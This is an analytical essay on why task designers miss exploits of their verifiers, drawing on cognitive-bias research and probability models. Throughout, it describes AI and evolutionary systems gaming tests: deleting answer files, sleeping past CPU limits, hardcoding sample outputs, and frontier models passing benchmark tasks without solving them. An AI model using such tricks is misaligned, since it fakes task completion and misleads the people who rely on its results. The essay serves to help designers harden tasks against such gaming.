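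People can also keep rejecting an idea after it has become workable. In their third experiment, Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in a particular line of play. All of them recognised that a standard plan worked in one position and failed in a second because one piece had moved. In a third position that piece was still in the way, but other changes made the plan work again. Four of the five Grand Masters saw this, but none of the other seven players did. Most of the players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. A designer who has correctly ruled out a route in one version of a task could likewise miss it if a later change opens it again.

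A known solution can keep people from seeing others even after it stops working. Players who had first tried the position with the smothered mate took an average of 78 seconds to find the short win in the version without it. Players of similar skill who saw only the version without it took 37 seconds. Neither chess study tested whether a break of hours or days would help, so we can't tell from them how long a designer would need to leave a task alone.

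### From solvers to designers

Everyone in these experiments was trying to solve a problem. The argument that fixation also makes designers miss exploits has four premises:

1. Designers have a working solution in mind when they write or check a task.
2. People with a working solution attend mainly to what bears on it, and miss other solutions that they could have found.
3. This also happens when people try to imagine how someone else might pass the task.
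4. Exploits often depend on parts of the task that the known solution doesn't draw attention to.

Most designers of current agent tasks probably have a working solution in mind, but this is less clear for some older cases. Sims had only a rough idea of how his creatures might move. An expected behaviour might narrow a designer's attention the way a complete solution does, but these experiments didn't test that.

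There is good evidence that a working solution narrows people's attention when they solve problems themselves, and the conditions in task design resemble those that produced the strongest effects. The chess players missed better moves mainly when the familiar one was good, and the students overlooked the shorter method mainly while the longer one still worked. A reference solution passes the verifier, so running it gives the designer no reason to look further. The chess players had even been told to look for something shorter, but a designer may not be told to look for other routes at all.

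The weakest premise is that fixation also affects people who are imagining other solvers. None of the experiments described here tested task designers, puzzle authors or security reviewers. The closest evidence comes from Bilalić and colleagues, who showed 12 chess experts both solutions to the smothered-mate position and asked them to guess what percentage of players at each level would find the shorter one. The experts guessed 86% of International Masters, 74% of Masters and 59% of Candidate Masters, but the actual figures were 50%, 18% and 0%.

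These experts were poor at predicting what other people would find, and seem to have assumed that a solution obvious to them would be obvious to others. Designers may likewise expect solvers to take the route they know. But the experts were judging a solution that someone had already shown them. To foresee an exploit, a designer has to think of it first, and the experts' guesses don't measure how well people do that.

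A designer's work also differs from a chess problem because it requires listing possible routes rather than finding the best one. Bilalić and colleagues describe experiments in which people who had seen the names of some American states recalled fewer names than people who had seen none. Sheridan and Reingold mention a similar problem among radiologists, who can miss other abnormalities in an image after finding one, although researchers dispute the cause. A radiologist's job is closer to a designer's, because both have to keep looking after their first success. Still, neither recalling states nor reading scans involves imagining what another solver might do.

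Designers have some advantages over the chess players. They can work on a task for days, consult colleagues and read the verifier's code, which determines what will pass. Any of these might help them notice solutions other than the reference solution. But they might help very little if designers read the code only to confirm that the reference solution passes, as the players studied the board with the smothered mate in mind.

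The recorded cases give mixed support to the premise that exploits depend on neglected parts of the task. GenProg's deletion of the answer files fits well, since a program that sorts or calculates correctly doesn't need to touch them. The empty list fits less well, because the flaw was in the program's output, which the designers were checking. They may not have thought to check for missing items because any correct sort keeps them all, so thinking carefully about a correct solution wouldn't have revealed the gap.

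The chess experiments were convincing because a second group, without the familiar solution, found the shorter win. There was no such comparison for Krcah, so nobody knows whether he would have foreseen the upside-down pole if he had never pictured a jumping creature. To test this in designers, researchers could give two groups the same task and verifier, show the reference solution to only one group, and ask both to list ways of passing without doing the intended work. If fixation matters, the group that hasn't seen the solution should find more exploits. If both groups miss the same ones, those exploits may be hard for anyone to find in the time available.

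## Why designers test that a task works and not whether it can be beaten

Fixation affects which solutions a designer thinks of. Designers also have to choose which attempts to run through the verifier before releasing a task, and the obvious first choice is the reference solution. If it passes, the task is solvable, but the designer still doesn't know what else would pass. Since 1960, psychologists have used a puzzle about three numbers to study how people check a belief by testing cases they expect to fit it.

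### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 conformed to a simple rule. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set conformed. He instructed them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

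Six students were right the first time they announced a rule, 22 announced a wrong rule, and one never announced any. The most common wrong answer was that the numbers go up in twos. One student tried 8, 10, 12; then 14, 16, 18; then 20, 22, 24; then 1, 3, 5. All four fit the rule, so she announced that each number was two more than the last.

Every set that goes up in twos also goes up, so she could have kept testing such sets forever without discovering her mistake. The set 2, 4, 7 would have exposed it, because it breaks her rule but conforms to Wason's. A set like 6, 4, 2 would not have helped, because it breaks both rules. Of the 22 students who began with a wrong rule, 15 had not tried any set that conflicted with the reasons they had written down. They also stopped early, after an average of 3.7 sets, compared with eight for the students who were right the first time.

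Wason considered other explanations. The students might have been guessing to leave, but he thought this unlikely because they seemed motivated and were surprised to be wrong. They might also have assumed, from experience with number-series puzzles, that only one rule could fit. His instructions may have contributed too, since they asked students to use as few sets as possible.

Of the 13 students who announced only one wrong rule, ten gave the correct rule on their next attempt. Being told they were wrong was apparently enough to make them look further. Designers get no such warning when a verifier accepts solutions it should reject, because the reference solution still passes.

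### When positive tests make sense

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argue that much of what psychologists had called confirmation bias is really a general habit, which they name the positive test strategy. People test a belief mainly by examining cases where they expect the answer to be yes. A negative test examines a case where they expect the answer to be no. Whether either kind of test can expose a mistake depends on how the believed rule relates to the true one. Suppose someone believes that the rule is "increasing by two":

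| True rule | Compared with the believed rule | Can a positive test refute the belief? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Wider | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 conforms |
| Three even numbers | Overlapping | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't conform | Yes: 4, 6, 2 conforms |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | Narrower | Yes: 1, 3, 5 doesn't conform | No |

Two other relations are possible. If the rules have no cases in common, any positive test refutes the belief, and if they are identical, no test can. Wason deliberately chose a true rule wider than the ones people would think of, and in that arrangement positive tests always mislead.

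Positive tests work well when people are trying to identify something rare. Suppose a proportion *t* of cases have some property, and the believed rule picks out the same proportion. The rule then wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out. If *f* is the chance that a positive test exposes an error and *m* is the chance that a negative test does, then *f* × *t* = *m* × (1 − *t*). For a disease that affects 1% of people, *f* is 99 times *m*. If half the people a doctor expects to be ill are healthy, examining one of them exposes an error half the time, compared with about once in 200 tries for people the doctor expects to be healthy.

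Looking for cases that a rule excludes is therefore different from looking for cases likely to prove it wrong, although the two happened to coincide in Wason's task. Klayman and Ha add that the choice of which cases to test should depend on which error would be worse. An employer who mainly fears hiring incompetent people should check up on those judged competent, whereas someone screening for a dangerous infection should retest people who tested negative.

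### What running the reference solution can show

A designer usually believes that the set of solutions the verifier accepts, *A*, equals the set of intended solutions, *I*. Running the reference solution is a positive test of this belief. If the solution fails, the verifier is too strict. But an unintended solution lies outside *I*, so running more intended solutions cannot reveal one. The 2-4-6 task poses the same problem, because the actual rule, like *A*, is wider than the one the person testing it has in mind.

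Running the reference solution shows only that the verifier accepts similar attempts, and it may still reject correct solutions that take a different approach. The tests in SWE-bench Verified came with fixes that passed them, yet OpenAI's audit found that many of the tests would reject other correct fixes. Running several different correct solutions would have caught some of those errors.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program that turns a file of sales into a report. The new program must finish within a second and produce the same reports as before. The designer tests three possible verifiers on four attempts, one that must pass and three that must fail. The first verifier measures only the running time. The second also compares the output for a sample file with the correct report, and the third repeats that comparison on another file that the solver has not seen.

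| Attempt | What should happen | Time only | Time and sample file | Time, sample file and unseen file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reference solution, a faster program with correct reports | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| The original slow program | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| A program that prints nothing | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| A program that prints the sample file's report for every input | Fail | **Pass** | **Pass** | Fail |

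The reference solution passes all three verifiers, so running it doesn't help choose between them. The original program is a bad attempt, but it doesn't distinguish them either. It is still worth running, because a pass would mean the task was complete before anyone started. The other two attempts expose gaps because each meets the requirement the designer remembered to check but breaks one the designer forgot. Even the third verifier may have gaps, for example if neither file contains a refund and the new program handles refunds wrongly.

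The defence of positive tests applies only partly here. Passing attempts are rare, so a designer who picked bad attempts at random would see nearly all of them fail and learn little. But the calculation for rare properties assumes that the intended and accepted sets are about the same size, and that cases are drawn at random. A verifier that measures only time accepts far more programs than anyone intended. And a searcher that learns from its score moves towards whatever passes, so a gap can matter even if random attempts would almost never hit it.

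Klayman and Ha describe another kind of positive test, which takes cases known to have the property and checks whether they fit the rule. A designer can do this by reading attempts that passed and checking whether they did the task as intended. Suppose that 1,000 of a million attempts pass, that 100 of these are unintended solutions, and that no intended solution fails. A designer who reads a random passing attempt then has a one in ten chance of finding an unintended solution, while one who runs a random bad attempt has a chance of about one in 10,000.

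Krcah found the upside-down pole in much this way, by watching the creatures with suspiciously high scores. But before release, the only passing attempt may be the reference solution, which the designer already knows is legitimate.

### Evidence from software testers

Software testers do work similar to that of task designers, turning a description of what a program should do into checks. In *Empirical Analysis of Factors Affecting Confirmation Bias Levels of Software Engineers*, Calikli and Bener describe confirmation bias among testers as a tendency to make the code run instead of working out how to make it fail.

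*The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing* (Salman, 2019) reports an experiment with 42 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland, most of whom had almost no testing experience. They received a requirements document and a screenshot for MusicFone, an application that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts, and designed test cases on paper without running them.

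The researchers classified a test as consistent if it checked something the specification states, and inconsistent if it checked something the specification leaves open. For example, if the specification says only that a phone number field accepts digits, a test of whether the field also accepts a plus sign for international calls is inconsistent. Two researchers independently classified a sample of the tests, and their agreement was substantial, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement.

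The students produced 371 valid tests, and consistent tests clearly outnumbered inconsistent ones. The effect was large (*r* = 0.60, where 0.5 counts as large), and a difference this big would be very unlikely to arise by chance (*p* ≈ 0.00000002).

The researchers also measured what share of the possible tests each student had covered. They listed 18 consistent tests and 50 inconsistent ones, including 13 that they had missed and added from the students' work. Each student's bias score was the share of consistent tests covered minus the share of inconsistent tests covered. All 42 students had positive scores, and the lowest was 0.062.

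This score exaggerates the imbalance. A student who wrote five tests of each kind would get 5/18 − 5/50, or about 0.18, and would appear biased. To score zero, a student would need to write nearly three inconsistent tests for every consistent one. Comparing the counts directly avoids this problem, but the students wrote about nine tests each, and none covered all 18 consistent cases. Someone who sensibly began with the stated requirements would still have been working through them at the end. This doesn't fully explain the result, because six of the 21 students who had an hour finished early. They had time to test unusual cases but either thought of no more or chose to stop.

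The other 21 students had 30 minutes, with three reminders of the time remaining, although a pilot group had needed 45 minutes on average. The shorter limit made students feel more hurried, with a median time-pressure rating of 83 out of 100, compared with 55 in the other group. But it didn't make their tests significantly more one-sided, and the average bias score was slightly higher in the group with more time (*d* = −0.36, a small effect).

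*Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined this experiment with three replications, one internal and two at outside sites. Across the four experiments, students significantly preferred consistent tests, and time pressure significantly increased that preference, which the Oulu experiment alone had not shown. The combined results deserve more weight, because an experiment with 21 students per group could easily miss a modest effect. But results differed between sites, and none of the site characteristics the researchers examined explained why.

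In a 2013 experiment in industry, Causevic and colleagues found that participants wrote significantly more positive tests than negative ones, although the negative tests were more likely to find defects. *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing* describes confirmation bias among 12 people working on a hypothetical testing problem, and reports that working together often led to groupthink. That sample is too small to show how common either problem is.

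Mohanani, Salman and colleagues (2017) surveyed the wider literature in *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* and found 65 articles on 37 biases. Of the articles, 23 dealt with confirmation bias, second only to the 26 on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an initial estimate. These counts measure how often researchers studied each bias, not how much damage it does. Mohanani and colleagues link confirmation bias to the common practice of writing unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, to confirm that code works.

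### Bias or instructions?

Testers may follow the specification because that is their job. Someone who is given a requirements document and asked to write tests will reasonably test the requirements. In that case, the Oulu experiment shows that testers follow the document they are given, and it provides little evidence about how people reason.

This objection is hard to dismiss because of how the researchers classified tests. If the specification says that a field rejects letters, a test that checks whether it rejects them counts as consistent, even though it is a negative test of the belief that the field accepts only valid input. The counts therefore measure how closely students followed the specification, which is related to positive testing but not the same.

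Experiments from the 1990s also give the objection some support. Leventhal and colleagues (1994) found that testers showed less positive test bias when the specification was complete, that is, when it also described what the program should do with invalid input. If people test invalid input once the specification mentions it, incomplete specifications cause part of the bias. But related experiments by the same group were inconclusive on this point.

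Instructions can't be the whole explanation, however. The Oulu students wrote few inconsistent tests even though their teachers had encouraged them in every lecture to think of some. But the example on their answer form was a consistent test and the exercise didn't count towards their grade, which weakens this evidence.

Wason's experiment separates the two explanations more clearly. His students had no specification to follow, and he reminded them that their aim was "not simply to find numbers which conform to the rule". Most still tested only numbers they expected to conform. Research presented at PPIG (2010), a workshop on the psychology of programming, gave reasoning tests to 88 software company employees and computer engineering students, which also measured bias without a specification. People with stronger reasoning skills showed less bias, regardless of their experience or the size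 of their company.

How people test a hypothesis also depends on their role. In *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* (1989), students consistently looked for disconfirming evidence when they only had to assess a hypothesis, but used a different strategy in the 2-4-6 task, where they also had to come up with one. A designer who writes a verifier and then checks it is closer to the second situation, so a colleague who only assesses the finished verifier might test it more severely, even with the same instructions.

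This evidence suggests that instructions and bias both contribute, and the best fix depends on which matters more. If designers run only good attempts because a checklist asks for a reference solution, also asking for attempts that must fail should solve much of the problem. If the bias is strong, designers may meet that request with easy cases, such as the original slow program in the sales example, and still miss the gaps.

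Mohanani and colleagues note that warning people about a bias, or giving them feedback on it, rarely works either, and that intensive training is expensive. They discuss changing the task instead of the person. Tweney and colleagues did this with the 2-4-6 task in 1980. They kept Wason's rule but called sets that fit it "DAX" and all others "MED". According to Klayman and Ha, participants ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and ran positive tests of both, which greatly improved their success.

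A designer could similarly describe what a cheating attempt would look like and then try to produce one that passes. This would make the search for exploits a positive test of its own, although a method that works for number rules may not work for verifiers.

### Tests written for human coders

Lehman and colleagues remark that people write test cases with human coders in mind, which suggests a different explanation from positive testing. A designer may run plenty of negative tests but choose them according to the mistakes that people make. A programmer who repairs a sorting routine might mishandle repeated numbers or leave the last item out of place, so it would seem sensible to the designer to check for those errors and a waste of effort to check for GenProg's empty list.

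Another GenProg experiment fits this explanation better than it fits positive testing. The researchers had considered how a program might misbehave, and they limited the processor time each candidate program could use to stop it from running out of control. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. Lehman and colleagues note that sleeping did not count towards the limit because a sleeping program performs no computation. A limit on processor time stops an accidental endless loop, which is a common human error. To foresee the sleeping programs, the researchers would have had to ask how else a program could fail to finish.

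Klayman and Ha advise testing the cases most likely to prove a belief wrong. For a verifier, those cases depend on who or what will produce the attempts. Tests that were adequate when human programmers submitted the work can become inadequate when an evolutionary algorithm or an AI agent submits it instead, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

Using a language model to write the tests may not remove the problem, since such models learn from tests that people wrote. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (Salman, Waseem and colleagues, 2025) looked for confirmation bias in test cases designed by ChatGPT 4.0, then proposed dividing the work among several AI agents to reduce it. That model is now several generations old, and newer ones may design better tests, but they would still need information about the kind of solver the tests have to withstand.

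## Unstated assumptions, missing possibilities and hindsight

Some designers look for unintended solutions before they release a task. They may list the ways a solver could cheat and add a check for each. Any route they leave off the list stays open, and they may not notice the omission.

### Conditions that experts never state

Lehman and colleagues describe three searches that produced results no specialist would accept. In one, Christian Gagné's team used evolution to design a system of lenses. An earlier paper had used another method to find two families of designs that were probably the best possible, and the evolved design beat them by a factor of two. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick.

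William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find new low-energy structures of carbon, similar to the hollow cages known as buckyballs. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements with low energy according to that model. The algorithm put all the atoms on the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found another arrangement that scored extremely well and broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

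Marc Schoenauer tried to work out the structure of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions. He scored candidate layouts by a standard criterion from geology, and an evolutionary algorithm produced some that scored very well. An expert saw chaotic piles of many-sided rocks in them, and said that nobody with even slight experience of seismic data could consider them a solution.

Lehman and colleagues explain that scoring functions often leave out knowledge that experts hold implicitly. Experts find some solutions so ridiculous that they don't think to exclude them.

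The physicists knew that atoms can't all occupy one point. But no physicist would propose such an arrangement, so a model used only by physicists didn't need a rule against it. The same probably applies to the geologists' criterion. When experts choose the candidates, they leave out the absurd ones, so the written criterion seems sufficient on its own. Years of successful use by experts are therefore weak evidence that a criterion will work as the target of an automatic search.

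Fixing one gap didn't reveal the next, as with Krcah's and Ofria's repairs, even though the physicists now knew that their model could give impossible arrangements a low energy. Lehman and colleagues don't say how hard the physicists looked for other gaps.

### Predicting someone who knows less

People find it hard to ignore what they know when they predict the judgement of someone who doesn't know it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber called this the curse of knowledge in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989). In their experiment, one group saw financial data about several companies and forecast their earnings for 1980. A second group saw the same data and the actual earnings, and predicted the first group's forecasts. Their predictions were biased towards the actual earnings, which the first group had not seen. Trading in a market that rewarded accurate predictions cut the bias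 by about half.

Elizabeth Newton found a larger effect in her 1990 doctoral research at Stanford, in which people tapped the rhythms of well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers expected listeners to recognise about half the songs, but the listeners recognised only 3 out of 120. The tappers heard the tune in their heads while tapping, but the listeners heard only the taps. The chess experts who overestimated how many weaker players would find a win made a similar mistake.

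A designer rereading their own task is much like a tapper. They know that a sorted list should contain the original items, so a test that checks only the order can seem complete to them. This explains why designers leave out conditions that seem obvious. It explains less well why Krcah's second measure of jumping also failed, because he had already noticed that the first was missing a condition.

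The participants in these experiments were predicting other people, who share most of their background knowledge. An evolutionary algorithm has none of that knowledge, so a designer's unstated conditions don't affect it. A current language model can recognise that a 20-metre lens is absurd, which should make unstated conditions less of a problem. But a model that can work out what the designer meant may still submit something else that passes.

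### What a list leaves out

Engineers use fault trees, diagrams that list the ways a system can fail, grouped into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested whether people notice missing branches in a tree of reasons why a car might fail to start. They give the main results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

The full tree had seven categories: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". College students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. Some saw the full tree, and others a version with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

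Students who saw the full tree attributed 19.5% of failures to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to "all other problems". Another group saw a tree without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches. These students should have added the missing branches' shares to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%, but they gave it only 14%. The researchers repeated this comparison with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience.

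| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | Share "all other problems" should have received | Share it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The figures from Slovic and colleagues suggest that expertise helped somewhat, although they describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. Mechanics who saw the full tree assigned about 38 percentage points to the three branches missing from the shortened one. Mechanics who saw the shortened tree moved about 16 of those points to "all other problems", while students who saw it moved about 6 of 39. This comparison is rough because there were only 29 mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in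 Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

Forgetting the missing branches may not be the only cause. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* suggests people first give every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little. The shortened tree had four categories, so "all other problems" would start at 25%. This could explain why people didn't raise it to 47% or 61%, but all three groups gave it less than 25%. They seem to have actively judged it small, which fits the original explanation better.

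A second study by the same researchers found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all. A designer who writes a short list of possible exploits might similarly conclude that the task is safer than it is.

The comparison is limited because the participants judged a list that someone else had shortened, whereas designers write their own. Designers may be even less likely to notice gaps, since their list already contains whatever came to mind, but these experiments didn't test that. Designers also rarely have to estimate how many exploits are missing. Writing down a figure for "all other exploits" might make them take those exploits more seriously, though the students had to give a similar estimate and it was still too low.

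Professionals can also be overconfident in their own field. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that they thought had a 50% chance of including the right answer, and none did. All seven were judging the same embankment, so this may reflect a single shared mistake.

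The chapter mentions a real accident that came from a connection the designers had overlooked. The Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had five emergency cooling systems that were supposed to be independent, but their electrical cables weren't kept apart, and one fire damaged all five. A verifier with several checks has the same weakness if they all depend on a file the solver can change. Listing the checks separately would make the verifier look better protected than it is.

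### Traps in familiar code

*API Blindspots* (Oliveira, Lin and colleagues, 2018) provides closer evidence about programmers. An API, or application programming interface, is a set of ready-made functions that programmers can use. Some of these functions have security risks that are easy to overlook, which the researchers call blindspots.

In one study, 109 developers, 70 of them professionals, worked on six short Java puzzles, four of which contained a blindspot. In one of these four, a function changed a server's date by adding whatever text it received to a system command. A reader who assumed the text would always be a date would miss that the function could do other things. The developers described what each piece of code did, then answered a multiple-choice question about its behaviour. They didn't know the study was about security.

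The odds of a correct answer were 0.44 times as high when a puzzle contained a blindspot. For example, a developer who would answer 70% of the ordinary puzzles correctly would answer about 51% of the puzzles with a blindspot correctly. But the developers were about equally confident in their answers to both kinds of puzzle, and rated them about equally difficult, clear and familiar, so they apparently could not tell which puzzles they had misunderstood.

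Neither years of programming nor skill in Java predicted who would notice the blindspots, but the estimated effect of years of programming was so imprecise that the data were compatible with a large benefit or a large disadvantage. Replications give better evidence. Brun, Lin and colleagues tested 129 other developers with new Python puzzles in *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*. Blindspots reduced accuracy more than they had in Java, and experienced professionals again made mistakes about as often as relative novices.

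In *Software Vulnerabilities as Cognitive Blindspots* (2026), Ivory, Towse and colleagues preregistered their predictions and gave eight of the Python puzzles to 37 freelancers. Blindspots again made the puzzles harder, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 0.28. Neither programming experience nor security knowledge helped, and here the evidence favoured no effect, rather than being too weak to detect one. The freelancers also thought they were less likely than the average developer to introduce common security flaws.

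That study has weaknesses. Only two of its eight puzzles had no blindspot, so the result depends heavily on how easy those two were. On a reasoning test in the same session, 78% of the freelancers got all three questions right, compared with 17% of the people in the test's original study. Ivory and colleagues suspect that some of the freelancers used AI for the answers.

The three studies agree on the main result but not on the details. In the Java study, the effect appeared only in puzzles about input and output, such as reading and writing files, and was strongest in complicated code. In the Python study, it was strongest in simple code. Oliveira and colleagues had treated both Java findings as exploratory, and the one about complicated code now looks doubtful as a general rule.

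These developers were reading code to understand it, much like a designer checking that a verifier works, and not to find exploits. Oliveira and colleagues mention earlier research in which developers did consider security once someone had raised the subject. So the puzzles mainly show that experienced people can overlook a trap when nothing prompts them to look for one, but not how many they would find if asked.

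### Why exploits look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. So once someone has explained the car's missing branches or the atoms on one point, it is hard to see how anyone overlooked them.

Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). In one experiment, participants read about an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely four possible outcomes had been. People who didn't know the result gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Groups told that a different outcome had happened also gave that outcome a higher probability. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but the reported outcome still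 influenced their estimates.

Fischhoff's participants could see all four outcomes from the start and only had to judge how likely each was. But someone who reads about an exploit also learns of a possibility that the designer may never have listed. Once someone has mentioned atoms at the same point, it takes only a moment to see that a model of atomic forces should rule them out. Before that, the physicists would have had to pick this case out of all the unusual arrangements that their model might handle badly.

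A simple exploit may therefore have been hard to foresee, because its description leaves out the other possibilities a designer might have checked without finding anything. The same bias can make reviewers too harsh. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, a discussion of intelligence failures, warns that critics who know the outcome overestimate how well they would have done and underestimate the difficulties the analysts faced.

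Lehman and colleagues ask readers to make this allowance for the experimenters in their collection, and argue that the experimenters are well placed to report their own surprise. That is reasonable, but experimenters can be surprised by results they could have foreseen with a sensible amount of effort.

An exploit that looks obvious in hindsight may also have been fairly obvious beforehand, so hindsight bias is no reason to treat every exploit as unforeseeable. In Fischhoff's experiment, learning the outcome raised the estimated probability of a British victory by 23 percentage points, but people who didn't know the outcome already thought a British victory was quite possible.

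### When a designer should have known

There is good reason to blame the designer if somebody had published an exploit of the same type before the task was created. The designer could have looked it up, so the criticism doesn't depend on hindsight. Brun and colleagues note that most software vulnerabilities have long-known causes, and cite a finding that 61% of web applications had a flaw from a public list of the ten most serious categories. Exploits of AI tasks also recur.

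Krcah's tower is a good example. He was building on the work of Sims, who had already warned in his 1994 paper that creatures could gain speed by falling over. In both cases, a tall body earned a score that was supposed to require movement. Someone who knew about Sims's problem could have tried a tall, motionless body before starting the search.

This suggests judging whether a designer should have foreseen an exploit by checking whether exploits of that type were on record before the designer built the task. The test is fair to designers because it doesn't depend on how obvious the exploit looks now, but it still holds them responsible for what others had already learned. Its result depends on how broadly one defines a type and on which records the designer could reasonably have known about.

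A type of exploit should be defined specifically enough to suggest something to try. If "the score doesn't capture the goal" counts as a type, nearly every exploit was already on record and designers are to blame for all of those, whereas almost none was on record if a type includes every detail of the task. "A solver can score well by producing nothing" is specific enough, because a designer can check for it by submitting an empty answer. Weimer published advice to do much the same in 2013, so a designer who released a verifier with that gap today would fail the test. It is much less clear that the original sorting test's designers would fail.

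Krcah's upside-down pole is harder to judge. Tall bodies that scored without jumping were already on record, and he had just seen one himself, so he would have had a reason to try tall bodies under his new measure. But a pole that simply toppled might have kept its foot near the ground and scored little. Some of Sims's creatures offered a hint because they somersaulted, much as Krcah's pole did. Their somersaults gave them forward speed, though, so Krcah would still have had to realise that the same movement could lift the block he was measuring.

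The designer must also have been able to find the record. Before Lehman and colleagues published their collection, most such stories spread only by word of mouth, so a designer outside those circles was unlikely to hear them. Designers can now consult public lists, so the test should be stricter for new tasks than for old ones.

Hindsight can still influence the test, because someone who knows the exploit may choose a definition that makes an old case seem to match. To avoid this, an auditor could give reviewers the original task and the records available when it was built, without revealing the exploit, and ask what they would check. If those checks would have caught the exploit, the designer could reasonably have caught it too. If they wouldn't, the exploit may still have been foreseeable, but the record wasn't enough to reveal it.

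Designers don't always remember the exploits they should foresee. Ivory and colleagues found that developers missed even well-known types of flaw, and that knowing more about security didn't help. Designers may therefore do better to check a list of known types as they work than to rely on memory. But the fault-tree results suggest that a list can make the possibilities it omits seem less likely, so a designer who has checked every known type may be too confident that no new one remains.

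## Search asymmetry: how many attempts each side makes

Unintended solutions would probably surprise even a designer who had none of these biases, and so never grew attached to the reference solution or assumed a list of exploits was complete. The search is asymmetric because the designer has to close every route to an unintended solution, while the searcher needs only one.

### The designer has to notice every route

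Suppose a task has *K* such routes, and the designer closes every route they notice. If they notice each route independently with probability *q*, the chance that they notice all *K* is *q*^*K*.

| Chance of noticing each route | 5 routes | 20 routes | 50 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

If a task has 20 possible routes to a solution and its designer has a 90% chance of noticing each one, the designer will miss two on average and has only a 12% chance of missing none. For an even chance of noticing all 20, the designer would need a nearly 97% chance of noticing each one.

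These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody seems to have measured *q* or *K* for real designers, but an audit gives some idea of the result. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three frontier models to pass 1,968 command-line tasks without solving them, and the models succeeded on 323, or 16%. The Terminal Wrench collection, from the same project, was published with a slightly different count. If every task had 20 routes, designers would have had to notice about 99.1% of them to leave only 16% of tasks open. But most tasks may have far fewer than 20 routes, or the models may have missed many of the open ones, and the audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

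The audit shows that a task can have several unrelated gaps. One task asked for a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and the models passed it in three separate ways. The tests did not check that an installed package contained working software, that a running process was what its name suggested, or that the tool reporting the resolutions was genuine. Adding any one of these checks would have left the other two routes open.

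The same multiplication applies to a whole benchmark. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks. If each task had a 99% chance of having no exploitable route, the chance that all 89 had none would be only 41%. The audit found exploits in 13 of the tasks.

### The searcher has to succeed once

If each attempt has probability *p* of finding a particular route that the designer missed, then *n* independent attempts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one attempt finds it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

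If *p* is 0.001, five attempts have about a 0.5% chance of finding the route, while 10,000 attempts have a chance of over 99.99%. Around 693 attempts give an even chance.

The two formulas can be combined. A route surprises the designer only if the designer misses it, which has probability 1 − *q*, and the searcher finds it, which has some probability *f*. The chance that none of the *K* routes causes a surprise is then (1 − (1 − *q*)*f*)^*K*. With 20 routes, *q* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.001 for every route, this gives:

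| Attempts by the searcher | Chance of finding one particular open route | Chance of at least one surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 1% |
| 100 | 10% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 73% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | 88% |

The designer is equally careful in every row and leaves the same number of routes open on average. A task can therefore seem sound in a few trial runs and then fail once a system trains on it for thousands of attempts. If the designer has seen few surprises so far, that may be mainly because no one has searched much.

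### When the assumptions fail

Both formulas assume independence, and neither side's attempts are really independent.

Routes are often related, so a designer who notices one is more likely to notice others. Someone who realises that a program could delete the answer files will probably also realise that it could alter them. Suppose the 20 routes fall into four families of five, and the designer notices either all of a family or none of it. The chance of noticing every route rises from 12% to 66%, because the designer needs only four separate insights. If all 20 routes depended on one insight, the chance would be 90%, but a designer who lacked that insight would leave all 20 open.

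Differences between routes have the opposite effect. If the designer notices most routes easily but would never think of one particular route, *q* for that route is zero, so the chance of noticing every route is also zero. Fixation and the other biases create these differences by making some routes much harder to notice than a designer's general ability would suggest.

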